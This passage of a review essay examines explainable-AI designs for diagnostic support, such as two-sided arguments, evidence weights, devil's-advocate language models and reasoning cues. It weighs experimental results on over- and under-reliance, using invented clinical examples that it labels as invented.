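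The study also can't show that two heatmaps are better than one recommendation, because nobody received a recommendation. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) describe an experiment that would make a similar comparison, though they were still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation, then five with an argument for each of two diagnoses. Some participants get both arguments from one system. Others get one from each of two rival systems, which might seem more like a disagreement between experts.

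In *How to Explain in XAI?*, a related outline of the project, Fregosi (2025) predicts that participants will be more accurate with the single recommendation. The argument for the judicial design is that it keeps doctors thinking and leaves them feeling that the decision is theirs. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for doctors who keep their skills, but it would need to know how much accuracy it was giving up.

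The planned experiment also makes the judicial design easier than it would be in practice, because one of the two diagnoses on the screen is always right. If the woman in the invented case had heart failure instead, her doctor would see persuasive arguments for two wrong diagnoses.

The published results of the 2025 study cover diagnoses, confidence and perceived usefulness, so it is only an assumption that the doctors examined the heatmap showing evidence against their diagnosis.

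### Evidence on a diagnosis the doctor picks

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a design called "evaluative AI", in which the tool usually gives no recommendation. It narrows the list of possible diagnoses and shows the evidence for and against each one the doctor chooses to examine. In his example, the tool cuts seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

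Miller mainly argues that good decision-makers already work this way. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives only evidence for its own recommendation doesn't help with that search.

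In principle, the design works well when the doctor and the AI would make the same mistake. If the doctor suspects a clot and the AI would have too, selecting "clot" still shows her the fever, which is evidence against one. But she chooses which diagnoses to examine, so she may look up only pneumonia.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that scores each piece of evidence. The score compares how common a finding is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

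**weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)**

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 40% of patients with a clot have a swollen calf, compared with 4% of patients with pneumonia. The calf then makes the odds of a clot ten times higher. If fever with yellow phlegm occurs in 15% of patients with a clot and 60% of those with pneumonia, it makes the odds four times lower. Together they raise the odds two and a half times, so a doctor who started at 20% should move to about 38%. (These figures are invented.)

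Adding up weights this way assumes the findings are independent of each other once the diagnosis is known. A fast heart rate and low oxygen often occur together, so counting both in full would overstate the case for a clot.

In the main experiment, 302 online participants judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those in the evaluative group could select each price to see the evidence for and against it, but never saw the AI's answer.

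| | AI's answer and the evidence on it | Evidence on the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | Evidence on all three answers, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The error score, called a Brier score, penalises people for being confident when wrong or unsure when right. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others.

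However, the AI was wrong about half of the houses by design, which favours any display that makes people follow it less. Compared with a recommendation, the two-sided display cut agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right ones by about seven. The display would improve accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided the AI's mistake had picked the right price. Some must have picked the other wrong price, so the real limit is lower.

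Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, came closer to testing Miller's idea than the house-price experiment did. Some of Kornowicz's participants saw no evidence until they asked for it, whereas the house-price experiment, by Kornowicz's account, showed the evidence on the low price by default. Kornowicz had 375 people in Germany estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and sick days. The AI would have classified about 75% of such people correctly. One group could press one button to see the evidence that the person earned more than the median and another to see the evidence against.

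| | Error score | Seconds per stranger |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the group with buttons did only a little better. The differences in error score between the groups weren't statistically significant. The experiment shows that evidence made people slower and gives no sign that it made them more accurate.

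The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The house-price figures imply a level of AI accuracy at which a two-sided display should do no better than a recommendation, and an AI that is right 75% of the time is close to that level. Kornowicz points to other differences, including that judging house prices is a more subjective task. Both experiments used laypeople, whereas Miller had in mind rarer and more important decisions, which experts usually make. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer, but Kornowicz says nobody had tested it on users yet.

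Kornowicz's experiment is the only one in this section with reported figures on whether people opened each side. Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened both sides for all four strangers. Most people who opened one side opened the other within a few seconds. This is mildly reassuring, because selective exposure would lead people to open only one side. But participants hadn't recorded a first judgement, so we can't tell from the log which side opposed their view, and they had little reason to care what a stranger earned. Opening both sides also doesn't prove that they read the text.

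To infer whether people read the evidence, Le and colleagues had a separate group of 95 explain their answers in writing. Those given evidence on all three prices cited the evidence more often than the others did. The researchers acknowledge that having to explain an answer makes people pay more attention, so ordinary users may read less of the evidence.

### A critic that argues against the AI

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured view to test it. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the technique encourages discussion, but people can tell that the objections aren't sincere, and the person who raises them may lose standing in the group. Software has no standing to lose, which could matter on a ward where a junior doctor hesitates to contradict a consultant.

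Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had a language model play devil's advocate in groups that were making decisions with an AI's help. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* studies such a model in groups whose members have unequal power, and looks at whether people feel safe to speak, whether they voice their opinions and how satisfied they are. Safety, openness and satisfaction are good for a team, but they don't show that it made better decisions or considered the model's objections.

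*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared three roles for an AI that helps one person: recommending an answer, supplying analysis without a direct recommendation, and playing devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The researchers suggest that it reduced over-reliance because it challenged people even when the AI had made the same mistake as they had. Few other designs do this. The researchers' explanation is a guess based on the pattern of final answers.

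The increase in under-reliance is a serious drawback. In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier, the doctor and the AI agree on the right answer in 600 and on a wrong one in 150. A critic that always objects would challenge four right answers for every wrong one when they agree. If its objections led the doctor to abandon just one in 20 of the right answers, they would have to lead her to correct one in five of the wrong ones to make up for this. In the 150 cases where only the AI is right, the critic would also give her more reasons to keep her wrong answer.

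One remedy is to give reasons against the AI's answer only when someone seems too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave people reasons against its answer when their trust in it was high (above 8) and reasons for its answer when their trust was low (below 5). Over-reliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and under-reliance fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low.

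This is a sensible use of counter-evidence, but each version had only 30 participants, and the design requires measuring how much the user trusts the tool. Trust ratings, as described earlier, poorly predict whether people follow an AI. The design also again relies on persuasion by giving distrustful users a one-sided case for the AI's answer, which will do harm when their distrust is justified.

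The results for both tools cover only people's final answers, so they don't show why someone rejected the AI after seeing a counter-argument. The person may have read the argument and found it convincing, or may have taken the mere presence of an objection as a warning.

### Whether weak arguments look as strong as good ones

The main worry about two-sided displays is false balance, giving a weak argument the same standing as a strong one. For example, presenting the arguments for a clot and for pneumonia in panels of equal size suggests that the two are about equally likely. If the doctor already leans toward a diagnosis of pneumonia, the display also gives her a well-written argument for it.

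Part of the problem is that the display leaves out which diagnosis the AI favours. In the earlier Bayes calculation, a doctor who thought a clot 20% likely should have moved to 60% when the AI suggested one. If the AI instead presents a case for each diagnosis without a verdict, the display gives her no reason to move from 20% unless one of the cases contains a fact she had missed.

If the tool accurately shows how strong each argument is, the doctor regains that information, but she can also see which side is stronger, which in effect gives her a recommendation. A designer can't fully avoid choosing between leaving out the strengths and implying a recommendation. Participants who could see the weights for all three house prices could mostly work out the AI's answer, since they gave the same answer 76% of the time when it was right.

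False balance is more likely when the arguments are written to persuade. Fregosi writes that the justifications in the judicial protocol are "not necessarily factual", because their purpose is to argue for one classification. In the invented case, the panel for the weaker diagnosis could include a false claim about the patient. It would be safer to list only findings from her notes and to leave out any diagnosis that has almost nothing in its favour.

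Even with accurate weights, a two-sided display can't include a counter-argument that the AI doesn't have. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence favoured a medium price and much of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, although the right answer was high. Participants could look at both sides, but both came from the same mistaken model.

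The display seemed to help people notice when the evidence was close. For another house, participants wrote that they couldn't easily decide between low and medium. One thought the evidence for the two was equal and chose medium as "more balanced". Another made better use of the display, choosing medium because it showed the house's age as strong evidence against "low".

These experiments largely do not test the second half of the worry, that people will pick the side they like. The fracture study is consistent with it, since doctors kept 50 of their 61 wrong diagnoses after seeing a case that opposed them. But they might have kept just as many if they had weighed all three cases fairly and found them unhelpful. A proper test would record people's first judgement, vary the strength of the opposing argument, and check whether they give up their answer more often when that argument is strong.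 If they respond only to which side an argument is on, they are using the display to defend what they already believe.

### Information that advances the doctor's thinking

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* objects to nearly every design in this section because the doctor has to stop and judge how far to rely on the tool, whether it offers one opinion or two. The paper proposes judging each piece of information by whether it moves the doctor's thinking towards a decision. On this view, a tool could be useful without favouring any diagnosis or arguing about one. For example, it might point out that the woman's oxygen level is unusually low for such a small shadow.

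The researchers observed six intensive-care teams and then had 25 physicians think aloud as they planned treatment for four complex patients with sepsis. The physicians were fellows, who have finished their general training and are specialising. Each worked on one case without AI and saw a different AI display for each of the other three.

One display listed the features that made a patient typical of similar patients and the features that made her unusual. The unusual features turned out to be more useful. The researchers saw no influence from the typical ones, but a history of heart valve disease, which was unusual, led four of the five physicians who saw it to look for other signs of how well the heart was working and conclude that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who treated her without AI gave more than a litre.

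Just mentioning an option also affected whether physicians considered it. For a patient with excess fluid, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned drugs that remove fluid considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. In four cases, physicians dropped a plan after learning that few of their peers had chosen it for similar patients.

These cues prompt doctors to consider counter-evidence without arguing for the other side. In the invented case, the tool could flag the swollen calf as unusual for pneumonia, or report how many doctors ordered a CT scan for similar patients. If the doctor suspected a clot instead, it could flag the yellow phlegm. The physicians also objected to seeing options that no reasonable colleague would choose, which counts against designs that always present another side.

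But a cue can influence a doctor as strongly as a recommendation can. Peer behaviour is a poor guide when most peers make the same mistake, and a tool that reports what peers do could spread that mistake. Someone also has to decide which features count as unusual, and doctors would soon learn to ignore a long list of harmless oddities.

The evidence is also thin, since only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient. The researchers didn't score the decisions, so we can't tell whether a change of plan was for better or worse. They used recordings and the physicians' own words to note when someone engaged with a cue. This is more direct than inferring engagement from a final answer, but it misses whatever the physicians read silently.

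Timing may matter as much as content. Several physicians wanted to assess the patient first and see unusual features only afterwards, when something didn't make sense or the patient wasn't improving. That would keep the tool from influencing their first judgement, but a doctor who is confident of pneumonia and sees nothing that needs explaining might never read the line about the calf.
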